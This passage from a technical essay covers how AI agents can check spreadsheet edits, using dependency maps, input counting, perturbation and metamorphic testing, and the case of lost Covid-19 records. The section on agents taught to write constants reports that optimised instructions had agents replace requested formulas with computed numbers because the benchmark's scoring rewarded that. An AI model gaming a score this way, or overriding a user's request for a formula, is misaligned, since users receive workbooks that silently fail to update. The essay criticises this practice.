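No cell shows an error value, and the formula count rises from nine to ten, as it should. Comparing formula patterns doesn't catch the fault in Summary B2, because the formula's pattern should have changed but didn't. An agent that had worked out the correct total with tax, 264, would notice the result of 24 instead. In a large financial model, the agent may not be able to predict the results, but it can still work out which cells each formula should read.

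Inserting the order in the middle of the list does more damage. If the agent calls insert_rows(5), Davis, Evans and Frank each move down a row, but their line totals still multiply the cells in their old rows. Davis's total becomes 20 (the new order's), Evans's becomes 30 (Davis's) and Frank's becomes 40 (Evans's). The sum shows 170 and the figure with tax shows 48.

Deleting a row causes the same problem. If the agent deletes order 1005 through openpyxl, the total moves up to E7, but its formula is still =SUM(E2:E7), which includes its own cell. Summary B2 still refers to E8, which is now empty. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), which optimises written instructions for agents, includes a rule for GPT-5.5 to check the formulas and ranges on unrelated sheets after a deletion. This is sensible because deletions often break sheets the agent wasn't editing.

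openpyxl is unlikely to fix this. Shukla (2025), in *How can I insert rows in Excel using openpyxl*, asked on the library's mailing list how to make =SUM(A2:A5) grow to =SUM(A2:A6), as it does in Excel. Charlie Clark replied that users have to build and manage their own dependency graph, and that openpyxl "won't ever" do it because of the complexity. He suggested looking at pycel, a separate library for Excel formulas.

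An agent may not know that it is using openpyxl. Glama's *insert_rows*, a page in a directory of agent tools, shows the code of a tool that calls openpyxl's method, saves the workbook and returns a message that it inserted the row. The tool doesn't update any references, but an agent that reads only the message has no reason to suspect a problem. Glama rates the tool's description 2 out of 5 for how well it discloses side effects.

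### Excel fixes one reference and may leave the other

If the agent inserts the same row inside Excel, Summary B2 changes to =Orders!E9, but the sum may still miss the new order because row 8 lies just below its range, E2:E7. Microsoft's *SUM function* explains that a SUM range grows only if the new row is within it, and warns of incomplete results "that you might not catch". The workbook would then show a total of 200 and 240 with tax, the same figures as before the edit.

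The top edge of a range has the same problem. *Checks and Controls in Spreadsheets* (2009) gives an example in which a formula covers B51 to B66. Inserting a row at row 51 shifts the range to B52:B67, and inserting one at row 67 leaves the range unchanged, so the formula omits the new row in both cases. The paper recommends beginning and ending every range at a blank row, so that new records always go inside it. If a workbook already has such rows, the agent should insert between them.

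Dollar signs don't prevent this. Wyatt's *Adding Rows without Changing a Cell Reference* describes an Excel user who wrote =SUM(E$4:E76), believing the dollar sign would hold the top of the range in place. Inserting a row at row 4 changed the formula to =SUM(E$5:E77). The dollar sign affects what happens when someone copies a formula, not when someone inserts a row.

Excel can sometimes repair the sum afterwards. *Using the SUM Function* describes how Excel extends a range to include a new cell at its bottom edge once the user types a value there. Excel also has a setting that extends formats and formulas to data added at the end of a list. Microsoft's *Application.ExtendList property (Excel)* notes that the formats and formulas must appear in at least three of the five preceding rows, and a program can turn the setting off. An agent that writes cells through code shouldn't rely on either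 feature and should read the sum's range after filling in the row.

Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026), in *Kale*, tested how often people miss this kind of fault. Twelve people, mostly students or recent graduates, did tasks in Google Sheets, which handles insertions at the edge of a range much as Excel does but without Excel's warning. In a gradebook task, they had to add a column of project scores next to a range covered by an average. Ten of the twelve handed in the old average without noticing. Kale, the spreadsheet system the researchers built to prevent reference errors, didn't help with this task, and 11 of its 13 users missed the fault too. But it prevented the errors in two other insertion tasks, where its users could refer to whole columns.

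References that Excel normally updates can still break. In June 2024, users reported in *Adding rows in excel moves the reference from the cells* (2024) that formulas had stopped updating when they inserted rows, and that repairing Office didn't help. In *Excel Formula References Changing When I Insert a Row*, Brendon_Kelly (2024) described the same fault in several workbooks, and another user replied two weeks later that an update had fixed it. Such faults are probably rare, but they are a reason to check references after live edits too.

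Still, a spreadsheet program is the better place to insert rows. *Spreadsheet-RL* points out that a model using general-purpose code has to recreate the rules of a spreadsheet itself, and shifted row numbers can then invalidate its edits. Working through Excel also doesn't seem to make agents worse at other tasks. *Back to the Future* (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 with short, vague instructions on a benchmark for creating formulas, charts and pivot tables. On the stricter measure, the model scored 18.7% with openpyxl and 33.7% with VBA, Excel's built-in programming language. Part of the gap comes from openpyxl's weak support for charts and pivot tables.

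### Checking that every link survived

To compare dependencies, the agent first lists the links in the snapshot. A link runs from a cell or range to a formula that reads it. The orders workbook has 16 links: two for each of the six line totals, one from E2:E7 to the sum, one from the sum to Summary B2, and two into Summary B3.

Next, the agent needs an address map, which gives the new position of every old cell. For n rows inserted at row k, the map is

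- row r stays at r if r < k
- row r moves to r + n if r ≥ k

Here k is 8 and n is 1, so E7 stays in place and E8 maps to E9. Cells on Summary keep their addresses. If the edit deletes rows, the cells in those rows have no new address and the rows below move up.

Building the map by matching order IDs between the two files is safer than relying on the agent's memory of what it did. If the agent inserted the row one place too low, a map based on its intentions would contain the same mistake. Rows without an ID, such as the total, have to be matched another way, such as by label or by their position below the last order.

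The agent then applies the map to both ends of every old link and looks for the resulting link in the edited file. If new records belong in a range, the agent also widens that range.

| Link before the edit | Expected after | Found after openpyxl's insertion |
|---|---|---|
| C2 and D2 to E2, and so on down to row 7 | Same | Same |
| E2:E7 to E8 | E2:E8 to E9 | E2:E7 to E9 |
| Orders E8 to Summary B2 | Orders E9 to Summary B2 | Orders E8 to Summary B2 |
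| Summary B1 and B2 to B3 | Same | Same |
| None | C8 and D8 to E8 | C8 and D8 to E8 |

A correct file and the damaged file both have 18 links, so counting links isn't enough. Comparing the links shows two faults, one in E9 and one in Summary B2. The agent has to correct both, because if it only widens the sum, Summary B3 still shows 24.

Any link that the map doesn't predict also needs an explanation. The two links into E8 are new, but they belong to order 1007, so they are within the edit scope.

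The map doesn't show whether a range should be widened, so the agent has to decide from the request and the formula's purpose. A new order belongs in the total of all orders, but not in a formula that adds up only the first three. A row inserted at the edge of a range might also hold a note or a subtotal. If the agent widens every range that touches the new row, it will wrongly flag formulas that should have stayed the same.

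Charts also refer to cells, and openpyxl doesn't update those references either. A chart that plots E2:E7 would leave out the new order. For their benchmark, Uniyal and colleagues put charts, pivot tables and conditional formatting in the same dependency graph as formulas. They linked two items wherever the range one reads overlaps the range the other fills. An agent can treat charts like formulas and put their ranges through the same map.

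In a large workbook, one broken reference can make hundreds of results wrong, and a list of all of them is hard to use. *Improving Feedback from Automated Reviews of Student Spreadsheets* (Aguirre Reid, Kammer and colleagues, 2023) describes a checker that addresses this problem in student exercises by comparing a student's workbook with the lecturer's solution. One level of feedback lists every wrong cell. The next level uses a dependency graph to leave out cells that are wrong only because they depend on another wrong cell. In the orders workbook, this would remove Summary B3 from the list and leave the two cells that need fixing.

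### Counting the inputs behind a result

In a simpler version that needs no address map, the agent picks a few important results, traces each one back through the formulas and counts the constants it depends on. In the original workbook, Summary B3 depends on 13 constants: six quantities, six prices and the tax rate. Order 1007 adds a quantity and a price, so the count should rise to 15. After openpyxl inserts the row, B3 depends on only three: the new quantity, the new price and the tax rate.

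```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook
from openpyxl.formula import Tokenizer
from openpyxl.utils.cell import range_boundaries

def cells_read(formula, sheet):
    for t in Tokenizer(formula).items:
        if t.type == "OPERAND" and t.subtype == "RANGE":
            other, _, ref = t.value.rpartition("!")
            c1, r1, c2, r2 = range_boundaries(ref)
            for r in range(r1, r2 + 1):
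                for c in range(c1, c2 + 1):
                    yield (other.strip("'") or sheet, r, c)

def inputs(wb, start):
    todo, seen, found = [start], set(), set()
    while todo:
        cell = todo.pop()
        if cell in seen:
            continue
        seen.add(cell)
        sheet, row, col = cell
        value = wb[sheet].cell(row, col).value
        if isinstance(value, str) and value.startswith("="):
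            todo.extend(cells_read(value, sheet))
        elif value is not None:
            found.add(cell)
    return found

for path in ("original.xlsx", "edited.xlsx"):
    wb = load_workbook(path)
    print(path, len(inputs(wb, ("Summary", 3, 2))))
```

The code handles ordinary references. It stops with an error when it reaches a named range or a whole-column reference such as A:A, which is better than silently skipping it.

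The count also hints at the cause. If Excel inserts the row but doesn't widen the sum, 13 inputs reach Summary B3, because the old orders are all still connected and only the new one is missing. If the count falls to 3, a reference probably points to the wrong cell.

This check works even before the new row has all its numbers. If the user doesn't know the price of order 1007 yet and the agent leaves D8 blank, the correct total is 200. A sum that leaves out row 8 also gives 200, so comparing results doesn't reveal the error. The expected count is now 14, because the code ignores blank cells, but the actual count is 13 if the sum's range wasn't widened.

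Counting inputs misses some faults that a full comparison of links would catch. If an edit makes Summary B3 read an old tax rate stored in another cell, the count stays at 13. The count can also be right when a total includes the same orders twice. Say the agent leaves the old total in row 8, puts the new order in row 9 and writes =SUM(E2:E9) in E10. If Summary B2 reads E10, all 15 inputs reach Summary B3, but the sum adds the six old orders and their total, and comes to 420. The formula count would catch this error, since the workbook now has 11 formulas instead of ten.

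### Formula graphs for large workbooks

Tracing links cell by cell is quick on the orders workbook but can be slow on a big one. Tang and colleagues designed TACO to speed it up. It starts from an ordinary formula graph, which has one link from each range to each formula that reads it. A range counts as a single point in the graph, so =SUM(E2:E7) needs one link instead of six. To find what depends on E4, the program also has to find every range that contains E4, which it does quickly using a spatial index (an R-tree).

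TACO then merges the links of neighbouring formulas that follow the same pattern. For each link, it looks at the top-left and bottom-right corners of the range that a formula reads, and checks whether each corner moves with the formula or stays fixed:

| Top-left corner | Bottom-right corner | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Moves | A line total that reads its own row |
| Fixed | Moves | A running total, such as =SUM(E$2:E4) |
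| Moves | Fixed | A total of everything from this row down |
| Fixed | Fixed | One exchange rate that every row uses |

In the orders workbook, the six links from quantities to line totals become one link from C2:C7 to E2:E7, with the note "two columns to the left". The price links merge in the same way, which reduces the graph from 16 links to six. With 10,000 orders, the merged graph would still have six links instead of 20,004.

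A program can search the merged links without unpacking them. If C4 and C5 change, the program shifts those addresses two columns to the right and gets E4 and E5 in one step. This would be slow for chains, in which each cell reads the one above it, because the search has to return to the same merged link for every cell. TACO has a separate pattern for chains that gives the rest of the chain at once.

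Finding the smallest possible graph is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. Tang and colleagues ran a program that tried every way of grouping the links in a spreadsheet with 96 links, and it hadn't finished after 30 minutes. TACO adds one link at a time and merges it with a neighbour if it can, preferring neighbours in the same column. The result may not be the smallest graph, but it loses no links and adds no false ones. An earlier compression method could report dependents that didn't exist, which would make it a poor basis for this check.

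Tang and colleagues tested TACO on 593 large workbooks from Enron and 2,238 from GitHub. Merging reduced the number of links from 23.7 million to 1.2 million in the Enron files and from 179.8 million to 3.5 million in the GitHub files. Most of the saving came from formulas whose references move with them, like the line totals. The slowest cases took:

| | Without compression | With TACO |
|---|---|---|
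| Finding all dependents of a cell, Enron | 1.7 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Finding all dependents of a cell, GitHub | 48.9 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| Building the graph, Enron | 7.7 seconds | 16.6 seconds |
| Building the graph, GitHub | 40.1 seconds | 82.6 seconds |

TACO was designed for a live spreadsheet, which builds its graph once and searches it after every change. An agent checking an edit builds a graph for each version and may search each only a few times. The extra building time could cancel out much of the gain, so I expect a plain graph to be enough for most workbooks.

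 Compression is more useful when the agent has to read the links itself, since six lines are easier to compare than 20,004.

Agents that work in Excel can use VBA to find a cell's dependents, but this can be slow. In a separate test on a laptop, with 20 of the hardest workbooks, Excel took up to 80 seconds to find them and TACO took less than half a second.

### References that the formula text doesn't show

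Some formulas determine which cells to read only when they run. INDIRECT takes an address written as text, so if Summary B2 contained =INDIRECT("Orders!E8"), even Excel would not update the address when inserting a row, and Summary B2 would then show 20. The code above treats the address as ordinary text, so it finds no link to compare in either version.

OFFSET also makes the check inaccurate. *Checks and Controls in Spreadsheets* suggests using it to keep a total's range up to date. In the orders workbook, the sum would become =SUM(E2:OFFSET(E8,-1,0)), which adds everything from E2 to the row above the total. openpyxl treats "E2:OFFSET" as the name of a function, so the code finds only E8, the total's own cell, and misses all six orders. In a correct workbook, it would count only the tax rate as an input to Summary B3, instead of all 13 inputs.

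People often use INDIRECT and OFFSET so that a range survives insertions. In *Adjusting Formulas for Top-Added Rows*, Wyatt recommends =SUM(INDIRECT("A2"):A15) for lists that grow at the top, because Excel won't change the A2 when a row is inserted. An agent should search for both functions before it relies on a dependency comparison, and list the formulas that use them as unchecked. It can then test those formulas by changing an input on a copy and recalculating, because the spreadsheet engine has to find the real cells to compute a result.

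Names can hide references too. If Summary B2 contained =OrdersTotal, and that name stood for Orders!$E$8, inserting a row through openpyxl would leave the name pointing at the new order's line total. The agent can look up each name's definition and put the address through the map like any other. But some definitions are formulas. Excel Easy's *Dynamic Named Range* defines the name Prices with OFFSET and a count of the filled cells in column A, so the range grows as the user adds values. An agent that looks up that name still has to deal with the problem with OFFSET.

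A formula can also refer to all the right cells but calculate the wrong result from them. If an edit changes Summary B3 from =B2*(1+B1) to =B2*(1-B1), the original workbook's figure with tax falls from 240 to 160. B3 still refers to B1 and B2, and 13 inputs still feed into it, so only a comparison of the formulas or their results will find the mistake.

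## Changing inputs and recalculating: agents taught to write constants

An agent can test a formula directly by changing one of its inputs in a copy of the workbook, recalculating, and seeing what happens to the result. This temporary change, called a perturbation, can reveal a wrong sign, a broken reference hidden inside INDIRECT, or a constant where there should be a formula. Some agents write constants because their instructions tell them to.

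*SkillSpec* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that automatically rewrites an agent's instructions. In each round, the agent attempts 40 training tasks, and another model, Claude Sonnet 5, drafts new versions based on the successes and failures. The system then compares the drafts with the current instructions on separate validation tasks. A draft replaces the current version only if it brings a net gain of at least three tasks over repeated runs and no net loss in any run.

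One of the benchmarks was SpreadsheetBench, which collects spreadsheet requests from online forums. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, three accepted drafts changed the rule on formulas:

| Round | New rule | Validation tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate the result in Python and write the value. Leave a formula only if someone will inspect its text and nobody needs its result. | 33.3% → 75.0% |
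| 4 | Do this even if the user writes "I need a formula for X". | 75.0% → 77.5% |
| 5 | Do this even if the user asks for an explanation of a formula, as long as the request says where the result belongs. | 77.5% → 80.8% |

Under the last version, a user who asks for a formula in K6 gets a number in K6.

The round 1 draft also told the agent to reopen the saved file, look for blank cells and cover every row in the request, so it isn't clear how much of the jump came from writing constants. The two later drafts dealt mainly with formulas and brought small gains. On the final test, GPT-5.4 solved 42.9% of the spreadsheet tasks without instructions and 75.7% with the instructions this process produced.

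### Why the scoring rewarded constants

According to the revised instructions, the reason for writing constants was that the agent worked with openpyxl, which saves formulas without cached values. Even a correct formula therefore counted as a blank, while a number calculated in Python counted as correct.

Other automatically written instructions also advise agents to write constants. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) includes a spreadsheet skill that requires literal values because the tests would otherwise find nothing in the cell. A skill in *GraphSkillEvo* (2026) tells agents to prefer final static values on SpreadsheetBench tasks. The scoring probably explains this, since different methods for improving instructions produced much the same rule.

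Wang and colleagues had Excel recalculate each workbook before comparing it with the reference. This let working formulas score as well as constants, but it didn't stop constants from passing. To tell the two apart, a checker has to read the formulas or change an input and recalculate.

### Instructions that keep formulas live

Agents can also score well on SpreadsheetBench with instructions that protect formulas. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) automatically improved the instructions of an agent that edits workbooks in live Excel. Formulas there always have results, so the agent has no reason to replace them with numbers. With the improved instructions, accuracy on SpreadsheetBench rose from 72.6% to 84.7%. Those instructions include the rule "Keep live formulas live" for when the agent sorts or moves data. The instructions for another benchmark, of office work, tell the agent to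 build with formulas and to put any value a user may want to change in its own labelled cell.

An agent that uses openpyxl can get a similar result by running a spreadsheet engine afterwards. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted Anthropic's spreadsheet skill for weaker models. The original skill told Claude to use formulas for every calculation. One adapted version requires formulas whenever the workbook should update, and allows constants only if the user explicitly asks for fixed values. It also requires the agent to recalculate the file and read back the target cells. With this version, GPT-5.4 passed 81.3% of the SpreadsheetBench tasks, up from 67.5% with Anthropic's original.

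These percentages show that a high score doesn't require constants. We can't tell from them which instructions are best, because they come from different selections of tasks and DUET used a different model.

Two other skills offer compromises. The one in *MindMemOS* (2026) tells agents to write computed values if only saved values count, but not if the user has asked them to fix or rewrite formulas. Zhao and colleagues include a skill that keeps each formula and writes a cached value beside it in the file's XML. A program that reads only stored values can then read the result, and the user keeps a working formula, but the agent still calculates the cached value itself.

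### Testing whether a result responds

Suppose a user asks for a column in the orders workbook that shows each line total with tax. The agent calculates the six amounts in Python and types them into F2 to F7. They are all correct at the current tax rate of 0.20. To test the column, the agent copies the workbook, changes the tax rate to 0.25 and recalculates:

| Order | Amount at 0.20 | Correct amount at 0.25 | Amount in the edited file at 0.25 |
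|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 36 | 37.5 | 36 |
| 1002 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| 1003 | 60 | 62.5 | 60 |
| 1004 | 36 | 37.5 | 36 |
| 1005 | 48 | 50 | 48 |
| 1006 | 36 | 37.5 | 36 |

No value in the column changes. Summary B3 correctly rises from 240 to 250, but the new column still adds up to 240, so the workbook is now inconsistent.

Counting formulas would catch this mistake if the agent expected the count to rise from nine to 15. But an agent instructed to write constants would expect nine formulas and find nine. Changing an input and recalculating gives the agent a better chance of noticing the mistake, because it can see that the column doesn't update as the user needs.

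Some faults also pass the formula count. If the agent writes =E2*1.2 and fills it down the column, the workbook has 15 consistent formulas, but the amounts change only with the quantity and not with the tax rate. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial models, counts a number typed into a formula as hardcoding, because nobody can trace it to the inputs or update it there. To catch this, the agent has to change each kind of input that should affect the column, in this case a quantity, a price and the tax rate.

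A formula may still be wrong even if its result changes when the input does. If F4 contained =E3*(1+Summary!$B$1), Clark's amount would rise from 24 to 25 when it should rise from 60 to 62.5. Where the calculation is simple, the agent should work out the expected result and compare it with the actual one.

A cell that doesn't change when its inputs change can still be correct. In one task that Lan and colleagues describe, the agent had to rebuild a sheet with the sums as fixed values. Anthropic's recalculation script reported success, no errors and no formulas. It would have reported the same for that sheet if the user had wanted sums that recalculate, so the agent has to check the request to decide which cells should change.

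### Making the same change in both versions

For parts of the workbook that the edit shouldn't affect, the original can supply the expected results. The agent makes the same input change on a copy of the original and a copy of the edited file, recalculates both and compares those parts. Software developers call this regression testing.

*When, why and how to test spreadsheets* (Pryor, 2008) describes a macro that does this for financial models. It opens the old and new workbooks and, for each scenario, copies the same inputs into both, recalculates both workbooks and collects the results in a third. For each scenario, the third workbook has one sheet for the inputs, two for the results and one for the comparison. If the calculations are slow, the old version's results can be reused in later tests, so it needs to run only once per scenario.

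The method avoids the oracle problem, which is that testers need some way to know the correct answer. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, considers this the most serious obstacle to testing spreadsheets with chosen inputs, because the spreadsheet itself is often people's only source for the answer. He recommends that teams inspect every formula instead. But he accepts regression testing, because it only checks whether a modification changed something it shouldn't have.

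Regression testing is especially useful if the agent has rewritten a formula. Suppose the user asks for a clearer version of the tax formula in Summary B3, which is =B2*(1+B1). A comparison of formula patterns would flag any rewrite, right or wrong. Here are the results of a correct rewrite and a faulty one:

| Change made in both copies | Original | =B2+B2*B1 | =B2*1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 240 | 240 |
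| Double every quantity | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| Tax rate to 0.25 | 250 | 250 | 240 |

Only the change in the tax rate exposes the faulty version. This code makes that change and compares every cell that has a value in the original:

```python
import math, subprocess
from openpyxl import load_workbook

def results(path, changes, copy):
    wb = load_workbook(path)
    for (sheet, cell), value in changes.items():
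        wb[sheet][cell] = value
    wb.save(copy)                     # never the file itself
    subprocess.run(["python", "scripts/recalc.py", copy], check=True)
    wb = load_workbook(copy, data_only=True, read_only=True)
    return {(ws.title, c.coordinate): c.value
            for ws in wb.worksheets
            for row in ws.iter_rows()
            for c in row if c.value is not None}

def same(a, b):
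    if isinstance(a, (int, float)) and isinstance(b, (int, float)):
        return math.isclose(a, b, rel_tol=1e-9, abs_tol=1e-9)
    return a == b

change = {("Summary", "B1"): 0.25}
old = results("original.xlsx", change, "test_old.xlsx")
new = results("edited.xlsx", change, "test_new.xlsx")
for cell in old:
    if not same(old[cell], new.get(cell)):
        print(cell, old[cell], new.get(cell))
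```

The agent still has to read the recalculation report, and volatile functions such as NOW can cause false alarms, as they can in any comparison of results.

Pryor considers regression testing practical only if the layout of the results stays the same or there are few results to compare. An agent that has inserted rows can use the address map from the dependency comparison to match old cells with new ones. It also has to allow for new data. After adding order 1007, for example, it can set that order's quantity to zero in the test copy, and both versions should then give the same totals. It then needs a separate test with the real quantity, because a sum that leaves out the new row would also pass the test with zero.

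The comparison also can't find errors that both versions share. If the original sum already left out Frank's order, the old and new totals will agree after every change.

### Relations between results

A new formula has no earlier version to compare against, and the agent may not know what it should return. The agent may still know how two results should relate. For example, if every quantity in the orders workbook doubles, the total with tax should double from 240 to 480. The agent can check this without knowing whether 240 is correct.

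*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced this approach for programs whose output is hard to verify. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network where every link works in both directions. If the program reports a distance of 34 from one point to another, checking that no shorter path exists can be very difficult in a large network. But the program should also report 34 in the other direction. If it reports a different number, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

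A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. For the new tax column, the agent could use these:

- Doubling every quantity doubles every amount in the column.
- With a tax rate of zero, each amount equals the line total beside it.
- The column adds up to Summary B3 at any tax rate.

The typed constants fail all three. At a tax rate of 0.25, for instance, the column adds up to 240 but Summary B3 shows 250.

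A relation can miss a fault completely if the faulty formula happens to obey it. These are the results for four relations and four faults, each on its own in the original orders workbook:

| Fault | Doubling all quantities doubles the total with tax | One more unit for Frank adds 5 to the orders total | At a tax rate of 0, the total with tax equals the orders total | Raising the tax rate raises the total with tax |
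|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4 replaced by 50 | Flagged | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Sum shortened to E2:E6 | Missed | Flagged | Missed | Missed |
| B3 changed to =B2*1.2 | Missed | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| B3 changed to =B2*(1-B1) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Flagged |

Doubling changes six inputs at once but catches only one of the four faults. It misses the shortened sum because the total with tax still doubles exactly, from 204 to 408. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) notes that relations for ordinary software also differ greatly in how well they find faults, and that some keep finding the same ones. Testers typically use five to nine relations. Since each extra relation takes more time, an agent should choose ones that test different parts of the calculation.

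The agent has to base the relations on the workbook's purpose. Pryor warns that a test becomes circular if the tester derives the correct behaviour from the formulas under test. An agent that reads =B2*(1-B1) and concludes that a higher tax rate should lower the total will approve the fault.

A relation can also be wrong for a particular workbook. If the total includes a fixed delivery charge of 15, it is 255 with the current orders and 495 with twice the quantities, not 510. The workbook would fail the doubling test even though its formulas are correct. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) describes a violated relation as a strong sign of a fault, but the agent should check that the relation applies before it tries to repair anything.

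### Choosing which inputs to change

Changing one input at a time makes a fault easy to locate. If only the tax rate changes and an amount that should depend on it stays the same, the agent can examine the link between them. Summary B3 depends on 13 inputs, so testing them separately takes 13 recalculations of each version. Testing every combination is impractical, because three values for each input would produce 1,594,323 combinations.

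Panko addresses this problem by grouping inputs that should behave alike and testing a few from each group. In a list of 10,000 orders, all the line totals should have the same formula pattern, so the agent can test one or two rows, plus any row whose pattern differs. The total still needs a test that involves every row, because its formula might leave some out.

Changing several inputs together is faster, but their effects can cancel out. If the agent adds one unit to Adams's order at a price of 10 and takes two units from Frank's at a price of 5, the orders total stays at 200. An agent that looks only at the total would conclude that it doesn't depend on the quantities. Raising all the quantities avoids this problem in the orders workbook, but the effects could still cancel out in a model that subtracts one group of inputs from another.

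A better method is to give each input a value the agent can recognise in the result. Pryor checks that a lookup formula finds the right cell by filling the lookup table with numbers that show their position, such as 23 for row 2, column 3. The agent can test a sum in a similar way by setting all six unit prices to 1 and the quantities to 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, which should give an orders total of 111,111. If the sum leaves out Frank's order, the total is 11,111. If it counts Clark's order twice, the total is 111,211. One recalculation tests all six orders, and the position of the wrong digit shows which one to check. Excel keeps about 15 significant digits, so a list with more orders than that has to be tested in batches, with the quantities outside each batch set to zero.

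This also works for a sum that uses OFFSET to find its last row, which the dependency comparison can't read.

Setting an input to zero is useful for switching off part of a calculation, but it can hide a fault in that part. With a tax rate of zero in B1 and 200 in B2, =B2*(1-B1) and =B2*(1+B1) both return 200. The agent should therefore follow a test at zero with one at a normal value.

Panko notes that people tend to choose test values likely to confirm their work. An agent that has just written a formula might do the same by testing only the input it had in mind. It can reduce this risk by listing the inputs and test values before the edit.

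### Thresholds, branches and rounding

Some correct formulas don't respond to small changes. Suppose Summary B4 calculates the delivery charge with =IF(B2>=250,0,15), which makes delivery free for orders of 250 or more. Adding one unit to Adams's order raises the total from 200 to 210, and the charge correctly stays at 15. It would also stay at 15 if the agent had replaced the formula with a constant.

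To tell the two apart, the agent has to raise the total above the threshold. Doubling all the quantities gives a total of 400 and should make the charge zero. The agent should also test the threshold itself by raising Clark's quantity from 2 to 4, which gives a total of exactly 250. This is the only total at which mistakenly writing `>` instead of `>=` changes the charge.

*Metamorphic Coverage* (Ba, Jiang and Rigger, 2026) explains why some relations miss faults in formulas with branches. Its example is a short function that should return the absolute difference between two numbers, x and y. When x is larger, the function correctly returns x − y. Otherwise it returns y − x + 1, and the extra 1 is the fault. For 2 and 3, it returns 2 instead of 1.

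Under one relation, adding the same amount to both numbers shouldn't change the result. With 6 and 7, the function again returns 2, so the test passes, because both runs went through the faulty branch and produced the same error. Under another relation, swapping the numbers shouldn't change the result. With 3 and 2, the function uses the correct branch and returns 1 instead of 2, which exposes the fault.

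Ba and colleagues propose measuring how much code is used by only one of two paired runs. In tests on database engines, compilers and constraint solvers, the fixes for 50 of 64 known bugs overlapped with that code. They didn't test spreadsheets, but the idea applies to IF formulas, so the agent should choose pairs of inputs that lead to different branches.

Rounding can also hide the effect of changing an input. If the new tax column rounds to whole numbers, Adams's amount is 36 at a tax rate of 0.20. At 0.21, the exact amount is 36.3, which still rounds to 36, but at 0.25 it is 37.5, which rounds to 38. When an output doesn't move, the agent should try a larger change and check whether the formula contains a condition or a rounding function before it reports a fault.

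### How close two results have to be

Two correct formulas can give slightly different results because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. Adding 0.1 and 0.2, for example, typically gives 0.30000000000000004. An exact comparison would report a difference between two versions of a formula that do the same steps in a different order. Pryor often accepts any result between two limits instead of requiring an exact match.

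The tolerance has to be much smaller than the effect the agent is looking for. For the orders total, a tolerance of 2% equals 4, and one more unit for Baker also adds 4, so the agent couldn't tell whether the total had updated. The code above allows a difference of about one part in a billion, which is enough for ordinary rounding error and far too small to hide a missing order.

Rounding both numbers before comparing them is less reliable. Wang and colleagues used a comparison program that rounds to two decimal places. Rounding this way suits amounts of money, but it would treat tax rates of 0.20 and 0.204 as equal, even though the higher rate adds 0.80 to the total with tax. It can also treat nearly equal numbers as different, since 2.3449 rounds to 2.34 and 2.3451 rounds to 2.35.

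### Keeping test values out of the delivered file

Changing inputs is riskier than the other checks because it deliberately puts wrong numbers into a workbook. If the agent sets the tax rate to 0.25 in the user's own file and doesn't change it back, Summary B3 will show 250 and every formula will look correct. Chen and colleagues address a similar problem in software that is in use with the rule that test cases must not modify the production database.

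Restoring the old value afterwards isn't safe enough. The cell that holds the tax rate might contain a formula that fetches the rate from another sheet. If the agent saved only the value and types 0.20 back in, it replaces that formula with a constant. A crash during the test could also leave the wrong value in place. In a live program that saves automatically, the test value may reach the file before the agent has read the recalculated result.

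Excel's data tables let a user try other inputs without overwriting the originals, and Pryor uses them for simple tests. However, a data table has to be on the same sheet as the input it varies, so the test adds cells to the user's workbook. That can be worthwhile for someone who maintains a model for years, but separate copies of the workbook are simpler for an agent checking a single edit.

The agent should save the edited workbook first, make a fresh copy for each test and delete the copies at the end. Before delivery, it can compare a checksum of the whole saved file with one taken before the tests. The two should match, because the tests should change only the copies.

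## Row counts and key checksums: lost Covid-19 cases and altered gene names

Many edits, such as appending last week's export, removing duplicates or combining two tables, have little to do with formulas. The main risk with these edits is that records disappear or end up with the wrong identifier, while every formula still works correctly on the remaining rows. In 2020, lost records delayed the tracing of thousands of Covid-19 cases in England.

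### The missing test results

The daily Covid-19 figures for 25 September to 2 October 2020 left out 15,841 cases, according to UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting*. Public Health England (PHE), which collected test results from laboratories, found the problem on the night of 2 October. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Parliament in *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments* that an automated transfer of files from the laboratories to PHE had failed.

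There are two accounts of how it failed. FlowingData's *Excel spreadsheet limit leads to 16000 Covid-19 cases left off daily count* (2020) quotes the Guardian's explanation. One laboratory sent its results as a CSV file, a plain text file of comma-separated values with no row limit. PHE loaded the file into Excel, which cut off the rows beyond its limit of 1,048,576 per sheet, or 65,536 in older versions.

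The row limit is the press's explanation, and the government did not confirm it. In a letter published by UK Parliament, Baroness Harding, who ran the contact tracing service, wrote that some Excel files were not uploaded because they exceeded a size threshold. She also denied that an old file format was to blame.

The published numbers gave little reason to suspect that cases were missing. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020), daily cases passed 6,500 for the first time on 24 September and then stayed close to 7,000 for the next week, which could easily have been a real plateau. About 12,000 of the missing cases belonged to the last three days, so the figures for those days were short by roughly 4,000 cases a day.

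Everyone who tested positive still got their result on time, but contact tracers received the affected cases late. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) compared these cases with others from the same days. Tracing for the affected cases typically finished six days after the test instead of three. The study found some evidence of extra infections outside the household, but no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths. An earlier model had estimated more than 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 extra deaths. The study could follow only the contacts that people reported, so it may have missed some of the harm, but the model's estimate was probably much too high.

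### The count that would have shown the loss

The same check works for both accounts. For each file, PHE could have compared the number of results the laboratory sent with the number of records added to its central system.

Suppose a CSV file has a heading and 70,000 results. A sheet limited to 65,536 rows holds the heading and 65,535 results, so comparing the row counts shows that 4,465 results are missing. If the system rejects the whole file, the comparison shows that all 70,000 are missing.

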